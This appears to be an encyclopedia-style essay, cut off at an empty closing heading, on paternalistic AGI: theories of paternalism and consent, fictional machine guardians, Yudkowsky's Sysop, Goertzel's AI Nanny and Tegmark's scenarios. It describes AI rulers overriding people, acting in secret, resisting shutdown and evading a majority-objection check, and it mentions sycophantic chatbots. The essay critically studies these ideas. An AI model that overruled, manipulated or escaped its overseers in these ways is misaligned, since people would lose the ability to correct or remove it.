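# Paternalistic AGI and why people might accept its rule

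## What a paternalistic AGI would be

A paternalistic AGI is a hypothetical computer system that has power over a society and uses that power for what it judges to be people's good, even against their wishes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. The idea matters for AI governance because people might welcome such a ruler and then find they could not remove it.

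Suppose an AGI governs a country in which forty thousand people cut stone for a living. The dust scars their lungs. They know this, but most stay because the trade pays well and their parents were in it. The AGI closes the quarries and workshops, finds every cutter another job, and tells the families in the quarry towns to move. It does not ask them first. Many are furious for a year or two. Ten years later, most breathe easily, like their new work well enough, and thank the AGI.

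### Paternalism

The word "paternalism" comes from the Latin for father. Suber (1999), in *Paternalism*, says it is controversial because it combines a benevolent end with coercive means. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines it more exactly in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. An act is paternalistic towards someone if it interferes with their liberty or autonomy, they have not consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will promote their welfare, interests or values. The AGI's closure of the quarries fits this definition because it took away work the cutters had chosen, without their consent, to protect their lungs.

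On this account, interference includes force, lying, and withholding information that a person has a right to. Someone who doesn't know about an act has not consented to it, even if they never refused. An AGI that never showed school leavers the vacancies in stonecutting would be acting paternalistically towards them, although none of them objected.

The condition about motive is harder to apply, because rulers seldom have only one. Dworkin's 1972 essay *Paternalism* gives the example of a law that required motorcyclists to wear helmets. The Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld it on the ground that riders without helmets might come to depend on public support, which is a concern for taxpayers. If the AGI closed the quarries partly to free hospital beds, the closure would be only partly paternalistic. And if the dust drifted over a school, closing the quarries would protect third parties, which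 is not paternalism.

The closure also restricts people it does not protect. The quarry owners lose their business with no benefit to their own health, and they can fairly say that none of the cutters was complaining. Dworkin calls this "impure" paternalism. He thinks it may need a stronger justification than pure paternalism, in which the people restricted are the people protected.

Philosophers also disagree about how far a paternalist may go. A soft paternalist would let the AGI halt work only long enough to make sure the cutters understood the danger. A hard paternalist would sometimes let it keep the gates shut even if they did. A separate question is whether the AGI may overrule people's ends as well as their means. If the cutters want long lives above all and have misjudged the dust, the AGI is correcting their choice of means, which a weak paternalist can approve. If they care more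 about the craft than about their last ten years, the AGI is overruling what they value, which only a strong paternalist would defend. The AGI in the example is a hard paternalist, and toward some of the cutters a strong one.

It also goes well beyond what London and Heidari's *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) would allow. Their formal account of how an AI system can benefit someone permits some paternalism. In their example, two friends are talking on a subway platform when one of them, distracted, boards the downtown train though she means to go uptown, and the other drags her off it. London and Heidari accept this because her friend knows what she would choose by her own values, she is missing a fact, there is no time to tell her, and the tug on her arm harms her less than the wrong train would. The stonecutters aren't missing any fact, and the AGI has years to talk to them. London and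 Heidari expect justified cases to be fairly rare, so anyone who wants to defend government by routine override needs other grounds.

### Wards and singletons

In law, a ward is a person for whom a court has appointed a guardian. The Florida Senate's *744.102 Definitions* (2024) shows how much procedure guardianship involves. A plenary guardian takes over every legal right that the ward can delegate, but only after a court has found that the ward cannot do any of the tasks needed to care for themselves or their property. A limited guardian gets only the powers that the court lists. The court can appoint a monitor to report on the ward, and the clerk audits the accounts.

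More loosely, a ward is anyone whose affairs a guardian manages, with a duty to do so in that person's interest. The stonecutters are wards only in this sense, because they are competent adults, no court has examined them, and the AGI itself decides which of their affairs they can handle.

How firmly a paternalistic AGI holds power depends on whether anything else has as much power or more. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify. So would a friendly superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best people at nearly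 all intellectual work, if nothing else could thwart its plans. Bostrom adds that such a machine could stay almost undetectable in daily life and enforce a few background conditions, such as security.

So an AGI can be paternalistic without being a singleton, and vice versa. If the AGI governs one country among many, a cutter can emigrate, and a rival state can show that quarries with good ventilation kill nobody. Bostrom lists emigration, competition, the example of other countries, and invasion as outside checks, and points out that a bad singleton would face none of them.

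### Whose ends the AI serves

A different sort of AI could also close the quarries, simply because a human ruler ordered it to. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) distinguishes the two cases with labels drawn from the physicist Max Tegmark's scenarios. A "benevolent dictator" is a superintelligence that governs people for their benefit, and an "enslaved god" is one that carries out the wishes of a human elite. The paper rates the benevolent dictator as a good outcome for humanity and the enslaved god as good or bad. A cutter who receives the closure notice may be unable to tell which kind of AI sent it. The difference would appear if the ruler changed their mind, because an obedient AI would then reopen the quarries.

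Another possibility is an AI that is hostile to people or does not care about them. It might shut the quarries because it wants the land. Such an AI could arise without anyone intending harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes states that come to run on AI, stop depending on their populations, and begin to optimise for their own survival. Such a state might treat citizens as threats or inconveniences to manage. It could be very efficient, and could still look after people for as long as that suited it.

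A paternalistic AGI is distinguished by its good intentions, which the scenario assumes. Nothing in the definition of AGI makes a system kind, and Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. The assumption also covers only the system's intentions, so it can sincerely want what is good for the stonecutters and still be wrong about what that is.

### Why someone would do as it directs

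The AGI instructs one of the cutters to move with her family to a city two hundred kilometres away, and she goes. Her neighbours can see that she moved but not why, and most of what is at stake in the AGI's rule depends on her reason.

She may leave because the AGI will fine her if she stays, or because it is about to cut off the town's water. This is coerced compliance, which means doing as directed because the ruler will punish refusal or has made it impossible. The AGI may instead offer her a bigger flat and a year's pay. An offer differs from a threat because she can refuse it and be no worse off than before. The difference is less clear when one ruler controls all the housing and wages, because it can make staying miserable and then present the way out as an offer.

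Manipulation means influencing someone by bypassing their judgement instead of engaging it. Suppose the AGI wants a woman to move house and has worked out that she misses her sister. It could show her pictures of her sister's street every evening, or lie and tell her that the ground under her house is sinking. A milder method is to book the moving van and leave her to cancel it. The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein call such arrangements nudges, which change behaviour predictably without forbidding any options or changing their prices much. People disagree about whether nudges can be manipulative. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Dworkin denies that opt-out defaults are manipulation in any useful sense of the word, but concedes that the term has no settled definition. He also cites experiments by Fox and Tannenbaum in which people on the left and right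 each supported nudges illustrated with their own side's agenda and opposed the same nudges when they were illustrated with the other side's. People's sense of whether an AI was manipulating them might be no more reliable.

She may also follow the instruction out of habit. She has taken the AGI's advice on schools and her diet for years, and she starts packing without giving it much thought.

Deference takes more thought than habit. People who defer adopt another's judgement in place of their own because they think it better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority, which is built on this substitution. In his theory, a directive from a real authority replaces some of the other reasons for acting instead of being weighed alongside them. The cutter stops weighing the flat against the garden, because the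 AGI has already done so. Raz thinks the substitution is justified when following the directive would help her act on the reasons that already apply to her better than working the matter out for herself would.

Delegation is close to deference, but a person who delegates hands the decision itself to the AGI, for example by asking it to choose where her family should live. In principle, she can take the decision back. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines an extreme case in which people let an AGI decide what they eat, whom they date, what work they do and how they vote, to escape the fatigue of making choices. The paper calls them "happy slaves", though nobody forces them. The scenario is a thought experiment based on the claim that people already give up liberty for convenience.

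Last, she may go because she agrees. The AGI shows her the dust readings and the rents in the city. She checks them, talks to a neighbour, and concludes that the family should leave. She would also have gone if her brother had shown her the same figures.

Compliance is voluntary when people do as directed without being threatened or deceived and have a real option to refuse. Compliance out of agreement, deference, habit or desire for a reward can be voluntary, but whether it is depends largely on what happens to people who refuse.

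People who obey from any of these motives may also believe that the AGI has the right to give the order. The sociologist Max Weber called this belief "legitimacy". He traced it to tradition, faith in the ruler as a person, or trust in legal rules, and thought that it held a social order together more firmly than self-interest or habit could. Most philosophers use the same word for an actual moral right to rule, which a government can lack even when its subjects are sure that it has one. Here, "perceived legitimacy" means the belief and "legitimacy" means the right itself. The stonecutters' thanks are some evidence that they perceive the AGI as legitimate, but they don't show whether it has a right to rule.

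### Agreeing to be directed

The idea of paternalism that people accept seems contradictory, because paternalism requires that the person has not consented. If the whole country consents to the AGI's rule, it is hard to see what is still paternalistic about it. The answer depends on exactly what people have agreed to.

Dworkin takes his example from the *Odyssey*. Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to free him. When the song begins, he demands his release, and they leave him tied. Dworkin thinks the crew are fairly clearly justified, because Odysseus wanted to guard against just such a change of mind. Odysseus had consented specifically to being tied up by his crew to protect him from the Sirens.

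Consent to a government is much vaguer. Voters agree to a system whose officials may protect them in ways nobody has yet specified, and Dworkin compares this to a more or less blank cheque. He would therefore give the authorities a heavy burden of proving what the harm is and how likely it is, and require them to use the means that restricts liberty least, even when it is expensive.

Suppose the stonecutters' country voted by a large majority to put the AGI in charge of health and safety, and the cutter voted for it too. Years later it tells her to move, she refuses, and it moves her. She consented to the AGI's rule but never to this interference, so moving her is paternalistic despite the vote. It would be different if she had told the AGI when she was young to get her out of the trade at the first cough, whatever she might say by then, because she would have consented to the interference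 in advance. The law already has arrangements of this kind. In Florida, an adult can ask a court for a limited guardian, or name in advance someone to act for her if she becomes incapable.

Some psychiatric patients sign "Ulysses contracts", which authorise treatment during a later crisis even if they resist it then. Somebody has to decide when the patient's word counts again. Odysseus's crew could tell that the danger had passed because they could see the Sirens' island behind them. If an AGI were both the guardian under such a contract and the judge of whether the danger had passed, it could restrain a person for life without breaking the agreement.

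Later gratitude does not supply the missing consent either. Dworkin describes parents as wagering that the child will one day see the point of the restrictions, and he calls this "future-oriented consent". It may count in the parents' favour, but the child still said no at the time. Unlike most parents, an AGI would also be able to ensure that people end up grateful, by shaping what they come to value.

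Some compulsion is not paternalistic. Suppose every cutter would gladly give up the trade if the others did, but nobody can afford to go first. If the AGI closed the quarries, it would be carrying out the cutters' own judgement, which they could not act on separately. Dworkin, following John Stuart Mill, makes the same point about laws that limit working hours. Much of what a paternalistic AGI did might be compulsion of this kind.

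*Internal and External Paternalism* adopts a broader definition, under which interference that a person consented to can still be paternalistic if it runs contrary to their values or preferences. The restraint that the cutter asked for when she was young could then count as paternalism if she has since come to value other things, though it would not under Dworkin's narrower conditions. Under either definition, an AGI that people accept as their ruler can still treat them paternalistically in particular decisions. Whether their acceptance would give it a right to rule is a separate, moral question.

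### Where things stand

No paternalistic AGI exists, though some people in the industry say that AGI does. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "I do think we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes how the term has drifted since only technical papers used it. In December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the company's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). These claims are all about ability, and none describes a system that governs anyone.

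The evidence on how people would respond to such a ruler is therefore indirect, and comes from laboratory games, opinion surveys and the way people treat existing AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, describes one pattern in which users kept asking the AI whether their spending, dating or career plans were all right. The AI told them what they "should" and "must" do, and they often answered "you're right" or "I'll do it" and adopted its standards. These users deferred to a system that could not fine them or move them out of their homes, and they could have ended the chat at any time.

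## Stories and proposals about an AI guardian

Science-fiction writers imagined machines that rule people for their own good decades before AI researchers proposed building one. In three well-known stories, the machine keeps people safe. The stories differ in how the machine gets its power and whether people know they are no longer in control.

### Three fictional guardians

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), an inventor named Sledge builds robots called humanoids after his weapons research ends in a ruinous war. He directs them to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. The humanoids come to a small town and offer to do everyone's work. People sign over their property in exchange, and many are delighted. Then the humanoids stop them from driving, cooking or handling sharp tools, because any of these could hurt someone. People who stay unhappy get drugs or brain surgery.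 Sledge tries to destroy the computer that controls the humanoids, but he had protected it against human interference so that nobody could turn them into weapons. The humanoids operate on him, and he wakes up cheerful and convinced that he never invented anything.

In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four Machines plan the world economy. Officially they only advise, and managers may ignore them. The head of the world government notices small errors, such as too much steel and a canal behind schedule, and suspects sabotage by a society that opposes the Machines. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines made the errors themselves, each one to reduce the influence of a member of the society, because they expect humanity to suffer if their opponents win. When managers disobey, the Machines allow for it in their next instructions. They tell nobody what they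 are doing because the knowledge would hurt people's pride. The head of government is horrified, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, because wars and depressions will end.

The computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) takes power by force. The American government gives it control of the country's nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain, so that nobody can start a war in a panic or tamper with the machine. It finds a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles. The merged machine then takes over the world, promises an end to war and famine, and has people killed for plotting against it. It tells its designer, Charles Forbin, that he will come to love it, and he says he never will.

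Colossus rules by threat, and Asimov's Machines rule in secret. The humanoids begin with something like consent, but the people who sign do not know what they are giving up and cannot change their minds later. These stories are not evidence of how real people would react, but they do show that a machine's good intentions do not determine how it would treat people who object. The makers cannot control any of the three guardians, in two cases because they wanted it that way.

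### The Sysop

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave one of the first detailed proposals. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) is mainly about how to design a "Friendly" AI, meaning one that benefits people and does not harm them. He expected that such an AI, once far more intelligent than people, would probably become a "Sysop", short for system operator. It would run all the matter in the solar system the way an operating system runs a computer.

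He reached this conclusion by imagining a world without one, in which many AIs each ran a separate community under its own rules. Most would be decent, but sooner or later one would attack and take over everyone who lacked perfect defences. Yudkowsky compares this to turning over a deck of cards until the ace of spades comes up. If communities did have perfect defences, the rulers of a closed one could create and torture trillions of victims, and nobody outside could stop them. A single system underneath all the communities would prevent both outcomes.

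The Sysop would otherwise leave people alone. In Yudkowsky's example, a man who dislikes interference could do whatever he wanted with the matter he owned, but he would get an error message if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house. The Sysop might also require anyone who created a new person to give that person a minimum share of resources, because without such a rule people could copy themselves into poverty within seconds.

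Most of this is not paternalism, because the rules protect people from one another. In one short summary, Yudkowsky describes Friendliness as the elimination of "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". The word "involuntary" matters for a stonecutter who knows about the dust and wants to keep cutting. A Sysop that followed this summary would presumably warn him, offer to repair his lungs, and let him work.

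Nobody could choose to live without the Sysop, however. In Yudkowsky's scenario, it first sweeps the Earth with microscopic machines, then lets people either move their minds into computers and receive an equal share of the solar system, or stay on Earth as they are. It watches over those who stay, although he hopes they won't notice.

Yudkowsky did not want programmers to build in the Sysop as a goal. The AI would adopt the arrangement only if it predicted good results. He treats common objections, such as the claim that no single entity can be trusted with power, as factual claims for the AI to check. If they were true, a Friendly AI would leave many independent civilisations in place. This is a reasonable way to treat the claim that power corrupts, which depends on facts about minds. It works less well for the view that people should govern themselves even if they do it worse. Yudkowsky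 lists a moral objection of that kind among the factual ones, and the AI would still rule on it.

### A god to rule over us all

In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that some of his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. He hopes for a superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, then fades into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and disappears when nobody needs it any longer. He also says he must not program this wish into an AI, because the AI's values should come from what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition.

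Replying to the economist Robin Hanson, he denied that his plan amounted to "a God to rule over us all". He argued that if a set of background rules counts as a god, then the fact that people now age and die must count as a malevolent one. A weakness of this comparison is that somebody would have to decide to build the AI, and people can resent a decision in a way that they can't resent biological aging, which nobody chose.

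A commenter whom Yudkowsky addresses as Robin similarly argued that even a very abstract and generous plan for the world is still one person's plan, and that many people would see an attempt to build an AI to take over the world as "an act of war against them". Yudkowsky answered that someone who volunteers to split a pie fairly is not on the same moral level as someone who takes all of it. He said that by the commenter's reasoning, George Washington was a tyrant who happened to want democracy. Yudkowsky's answer addresses the suspicion that he wanted power for himself, but not the commenter's question of who had given him the authority to decide for everyone.

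The two men also disagreed about whether a single AI could ever be in a position to rule, and they returned to the question in the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*. Yudkowsky expected one research project to build a new kind of machine that would improve itself too fast for the rest of the world to keep up. Hanson compared this to a Bond villain outdoing everybody from a private island. He expected many firms to trade small improvements, so that no project got far ahead. He allowed one exception. If researchers learned to copy human brains into software when computing was already cheap, the first to succeed could make a great many copies very quickly. In Hanson's general view, a worldwide AI guardian could come about only if people joined together to set one up.

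In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called this kind of AI a "sovereign", meaning one with an open-ended mandate to pursue broad, long-term goals in the world. He distinguished it from an "oracle", which answers questions, and a "genie", which carries out a command and waits for the next. A Sysop and Colossus would both be sovereigns. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) note in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* that the researcher Daniel Dewey listed a sovereign AI among four ways to stop other people from creating a dangerous AI. The others were international coordination, a human project with AI behind it, and some other decisive technological lead.

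### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made the most explicit proposal for a machine guardian in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He was worried about the "Singularity", the point at which machines far more intelligent than people transform the world unpredictably, and thought nobody knew how to make it go well. He suggested building an AI less powerful than those machines to keep the planet under control while people worked out how. He chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves.

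His Nanny would be more intelligent than people, though "not too dramatically so". He puts the gap at roughly the one between humans and apes, which many readers would call dramatic. It would be connected to powerful surveillance systems covering the internet and the physical world. It would control a huge number of robots, and have links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in homes and other buildings. It would choose whichever actions it calculated would best achieve a fixed set of goals, which Goertzel gives as follows:

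- a strong inhibition against changing those goals
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own general intelligence
- a duty to give up power to a more intelligent successor AI after 200 years at most
- a duty to help end disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers
- a duty to stop anyone from developing technology that could keep it from achieving the rest of its goals
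- a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance
- a mandate to stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood its goals

The sixth goal comes closest to requiring people's consent, but it is fairly weak. The Nanny estimates what people would say if they knew about an action, without holding a vote. Even if it correctly predicts that most would object, the goal only inhibits the action and does not forbid it. The goal also protects only majorities, so the Nanny could close every quarry against the wishes of all forty thousand stonecutters as long as most other people did not mind.

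The handover would not return power to people either, because the successor is another AI. Goertzel calls the figure of 200 years somewhat arbitrary. If people did not know how to bring about a good Singularity by then, they could restart the Nanny for another couple of centuries. If they found out after twenty years, they would have to wait another 180, and he recommends patience. In a later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he also considers a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity permanently.

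Goertzel's argument has five premises. The first is that nobody can realistically stop technology from advancing. The second is that as it advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less money and skill. The third is that people will become less and less able to monitor dangerous technology and stop disasters. The fourth is that an AI Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably produce a good Singularity. The fifth is that a permanent or very long ban on new technology is undesirable. Goertzel says that the fifth premise is a value judgement and that the others are likely but uncertain.

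He compares the Nanny to government. People in the Stone Age did not need a government, he writes, because they were few and had few dangerous tools. He thinks people need one now, although he dislikes bosses and finds governments odious. He finds the Nanny odious too, and asks critics for a realistic alternative that is less odious.

Some of Goertzel's replies to objections openly admit how little control people would have. Installing the Nanny would take either unusual cooperation between the most powerful governments or one party that went ahead without asking anyone. Another objection is that the builders might secretly program it to obey only them. Goertzel answers that other people would then have a reason to capture and torture the builders for the password, which should deter them from doing it, and that an open, international and democratic project would lower the risk. He replies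 only "Oops" to the objection that somebody might spot a fatal flaw just after the Nanny had started, when nobody could undo the mistake.

Goertzel told his readers that they might enjoy having a Nanny even if they disliked the idea now. Commenters were divided. One was counting on a Nanny because he thought humanity was doomed without superintelligent rulers. Another said that dreams of superhuman patriarchs help justify existing oppression. Two mentioned Colossus.

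### Whether a limited guardian would be easier to build

Goertzel's fourth premise drew the strongest criticism. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, objected in 2012 that making a Nanny safe would require solving nearly all the problems of making a self-improving AI safe. If they are right, building a Nanny would save little work, and anyone able to build one could build a fully Friendly AI instead.

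Goertzel thinks the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals stable while it repeatedly rewrites itself. The Nanny avoids that problem by hardly changing itself. He also sees no reason for it to turn selfish, because he attributes the corrupting effect of power to human psychology. But its builders would still have to specify its goals, and a machine with a robot army and a slightly wrong idea of "disease" or "scarcity" could do great harm without ever changing them. Goertzel concedes that stating the goals precisely is a tough problem with no perfect solution. He relies on an instruction to keep an open mind to help the Nanny catch mistakes, and admits that it might misinterpret that instruction as well.

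Members of the discussion site LessWrong made the same point when Althaus (2011) posted extracts from the proposal there in *LINK*. One of them, jimrandomh, thought that temporarily limiting an AI's intelligence was a good safeguard during testing, but that a limited AI with full control of the world would be about as hard to make safe as an unlimited one. Its goals could drift even if nobody altered them, because the world and the definitions the AI used to interpret it would change. Because the AI was open-minded, it might also accept bad corrections along with good ones.

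He saw several ways the AI could get round the rule about majorities. Whether people object to an action depends a good deal on how it is presented, and the AI would be presenting its own actions. It could split an objectionable plan into steps that each looked harmless, or do things too complicated for anyone to understand. People might also come to trust it so much that they objected to nothing, which would be a problem for any guardian that depends on acceptance. If the Nanny governed well for thirty years, people would have good reason to stop checking what it did, and it could then learn very little from their approval about whether it was going wrong.

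Other members doubted that the arrangement would be temporary. Richard Kennaway pointed out that Britain introduced its present income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure and has renewed it every year since. Jimrandomh noticed that the Nanny's goals conflict. It has to suppress threatening technologies, but the more intelligent AI due to replace it would itself be such a technology, and somebody would need to research and prototype that AI before it could take over.

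Alexey Turchin, a researcher on global catastrophes, accepts much of this criticism and proposes a less intelligent guardian. Turchin and colleagues describe four levels of guardian. The simplest is a surveillance network with little intelligence of its own that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. The next is a large international project to build an AI that gets its ability from stored knowledge instead of flexible reasoning. The third is an "AI police" made up of many systems, each good at a limited task. The fourth is Goertzel's Nanny, which they think would be as hard to control as any other strong AI.

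They also ask how any of these would come to power. If one country's AI suppressed another country's AI projects, that could be an act of war, and a rival that saw it coming might strike first with nuclear weapons. A world government could install a Nanny peacefully, but they consider such a government unlikely under present conditions. They think states might give up enough sovereignty only after a frightening accident, such as a computer virus that used AI to wreck infrastructure around the world.

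In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin thinks that the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, most likely the American National Security Agency or a Chinese equivalent, could use narrow AI to learn all its rivals' secrets, including where their missiles are. The superpower could then force them to accept inspections, perhaps without fighting. The superpower's lead might last no more than a year, so it would have to set up worldwide surveillance and AI police in that time. Turchin calls this solution "dangerous but realistic" and lists corruption and private misuse of the system among its dangers.

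This reply does ease the technical problem, because a system that only looks for illegal AI projects needs no theory of human welfare. But people would have to trust whoever runs it. The intelligence service would judge what is good for people, so the result would be closer to the "enslaved god" than to a paternalistic AGI. Goertzel's critics fear that a machine would fail to carry out its instructions as intended, but under Turchin's plan people would worry about who gives the instructions, even if the machine followed them correctly.

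### Tegmark's four guardians

Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve possible futures with advanced AI. In four of them, a superintelligence that people do not control holds power over humanity and keeps at least some people alive.

His benevolent dictator runs the world openly. It divides the Earth into sectors devoted to different ways of life, such as art, religion or pleasure, and people may move between them. It bans violence and the building of rival superintelligences everywhere, and enforces its rules through constant surveillance. Most people approve, though some find life meaningless without real challenges. The protector god also tries to make people happy, but it intervenes so discreetly that many doubt it exists. It lets some preventable suffering happen because preventing all of it would reveal its existence. A gatekeeper interferes only as much as it must to stop anyone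 from building another superintelligence. A zookeeper keeps some humans alive much as people keep zoo animals, and those humans are miserable.

| Scenario | Do people know about the AI? | How strictly does it rule? | Do they accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | Strictly, with surveillance and punishment | Most do, but they cannot remove it |
| Protector god | Many doubt that it exists | Lightly, as far as anyone can tell | They cannot accept or refuse what they do not know about |
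| Gatekeeper | Perhaps only when a forbidden project fails | Strictly on one matter, hardly at all on others | The scenario does not depend on it |
| Zookeeper | Yes | Almost completely | No |

Only the benevolent dictator and the protector god are clearly paternalistic. The zookeeper does not rule for people's good, and the gatekeeper need not care how they live. Asimov's Machines resemble the protector god, while the humanoids would be benevolent dictators if they let people choose a sector where driving was allowed. Yudkowsky's later wish combines the protector god's unobtrusiveness with rules that anyone could discover, like the laws of physics. Goertzel's Nanny has the gatekeeper's main task and much of the dictator's equipment.

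The protector god is perhaps the most comfortable of the four to live under, but nobody could consent to it, because people wouldn't know who was overruling them. People under the benevolent dictator do know, and can say what they think of its rule.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, asked visitors to its website which of the futures he described they preferred. The people who answered had sought out a site about advanced AI and chosen to take part, so their preferences are a poor guide to what the wider public would accept.

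### Recent statements

The idea of a machine guardian has since moved from futurist essays into public debate among leading AI researchers. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said that trying to keep superintelligent AI submissive would fail. He suggested giving it something like maternal instincts instead, because a mother with her baby is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but she decides what it eats and when it goes to bed. An AI that made such decisions for adults would be paternalistic in almost the literal sense of the word.

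Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who led the creation of the ImageNet image collection, thought Hinton had framed the matter wrongly. At the same conference, she called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says it expects to let AI systems act more independently as trust in them grows. But it sees giving them high-stakes power that nobody can take back as a much larger step, and wants to avoid such decisions for now wherever possible. That position would rule out Goertzel's Nanny, which people could not switch off for 200 years.

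## How it would judge what is good for people

Anyone who builds an AI to do what is good for people has to decide what the AI should count as good. It could go by what people choose, by what they would choose if they were better informed, by what makes them feel good, or by a list of things that are good for people regardless of what they think. The decision matters most when people refuse something the AI thinks they need.

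Suppose three thousand people live in a town on a flood plain. A paternalistic AGI expects a flood to kill about two hundred of them within forty years. It offers every household a free house on higher ground, and nearly all turn it down.

### Four targets

If the AI goes by people's choices, it accepts the residents' refusal to leave. It raises the levee, puts up sirens, runs evacuation drills and keeps its offer open. This approach is hardly paternalistic, but choices can rest on mistakes. If most residents think the river floods badly once in five hundred years, and the true figure is once in forty, they have chosen to stay in a town that is much more dangerous than they believe.

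If the AI judges by informed choices, it asks what the residents would do if they knew the true figure. The easiest way to find out is to tell them, so it sends everyone the flood records and accepts the decision of those who still want to stay. Some may refuse to look at the records. The AI then has to guess what they would have decided, and it might move a family out of their home based on that guess.

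An AI that cares only about how people feel would compare the misery of moving with the misery of a flood. It might prefer to leave everyone in place and tell them the river is harmless, because they would feel fine until the flood came. Builders could also measure feelings badly. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) warned that an AI trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Chatbots have already shown a much milder form of the problem. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) recounts that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model more sycophantic, contrary to the company's own rules. OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted feedback.

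The remaining option is a list of goods that count whether or not people want them. London and Heidari take theirs from the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. On this approach, everyone is entitled to be able to reach a minimum level in several separate areas of life, such as health, bodily integrity and ties to other people, but may choose to live below it. An AI with this target would make sure that every resident could really afford to leave, and would then treat a decision to stay as that person's own idea of a good life. London and Heidari also say that an interaction should normally leave people with at least one option as good, by their own values, as the best they had before. Moving a fisherman inland would fail that test unless he found something there that he valued as much as the river. A stricter list that counted survival itself,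 and not just the chance of it, would lead the AI to move everyone out of the town.

### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is the most ambitious version of the informed target. He introduces it with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is for box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

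Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out the volition of humanity as a whole. It would model what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up together for longer. It would act only where the results agreed. He names three things that make such a prediction less trustworthy:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. A resident might stay or go depending on events that nobody can foresee.
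- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. She might resent the AI for moving her and also resent it for leaving her where she was.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. At a short distance she agrees as soon as she sees the flood records, at a medium distance she needs years of education and argument, and at a long distance she cannot understand the answer at all.

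Yudkowsky thinks that people helping a friend, Fred, should stay close to what he says he wants, because their guesses are unreliable and their urge to interfere with others "for their own good" is too strong. If Fred has heard their argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision. But Yudkowsky does not extend this rule to a very powerful AI. He thinks that giving Fred a genie that warned him about a fatal wish and then granted it would be little better than shooting him. So a human official who had explained the flood records would have to let the town stay, but Yudkowsky's AI might not.

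He suggested that distant predictions should count for more as vetoes than as commands, so the AI would need much less agreement to prevent something than to steer people towards a particular future. He was already revising the details as he wrote. The flood plain example shows that the distinction is hard to apply, because emptying a town to prevent two hundred deaths could count as either a veto or a command.

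The main difficulty is that people's wishes might conflict even after this improvement. Yudkowsky expected many quarrels to disappear once people had their facts right and had thought longer. He also argued that hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who care about everyone add up. If wishes still conflicted, he thought the AI should conclude that humanity does not want anything in particular and stop, because forcing an answer would defeat the purpose. This is a sensible safeguard, but it leaves the AI with nothing to do when people weigh things differently. For example, two neighbours may agree on every fact about the river, yet one may care more about living where her grandparents lived than about the risk of drowning.

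People's wishes might also converge on something terrible. Yudkowsky accepts that 80% of humanity might coherently want to strip the other 20% of any say. He would not add a bill of rights to prevent this, because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality on everyone. He would allow at most a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or stop the process.

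The AGI could instead go by what real people conclude after discussion. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) defines the will of humanity as everyone's considered judgements about possible futures, including those that conflict. People under its rule could then at least recognise their own opinions in the data. But to make a single decision, the AGI would still have to combine these judgements, and Konya and colleagues take no position on the right way to do so.

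### When the AI would overrule someone

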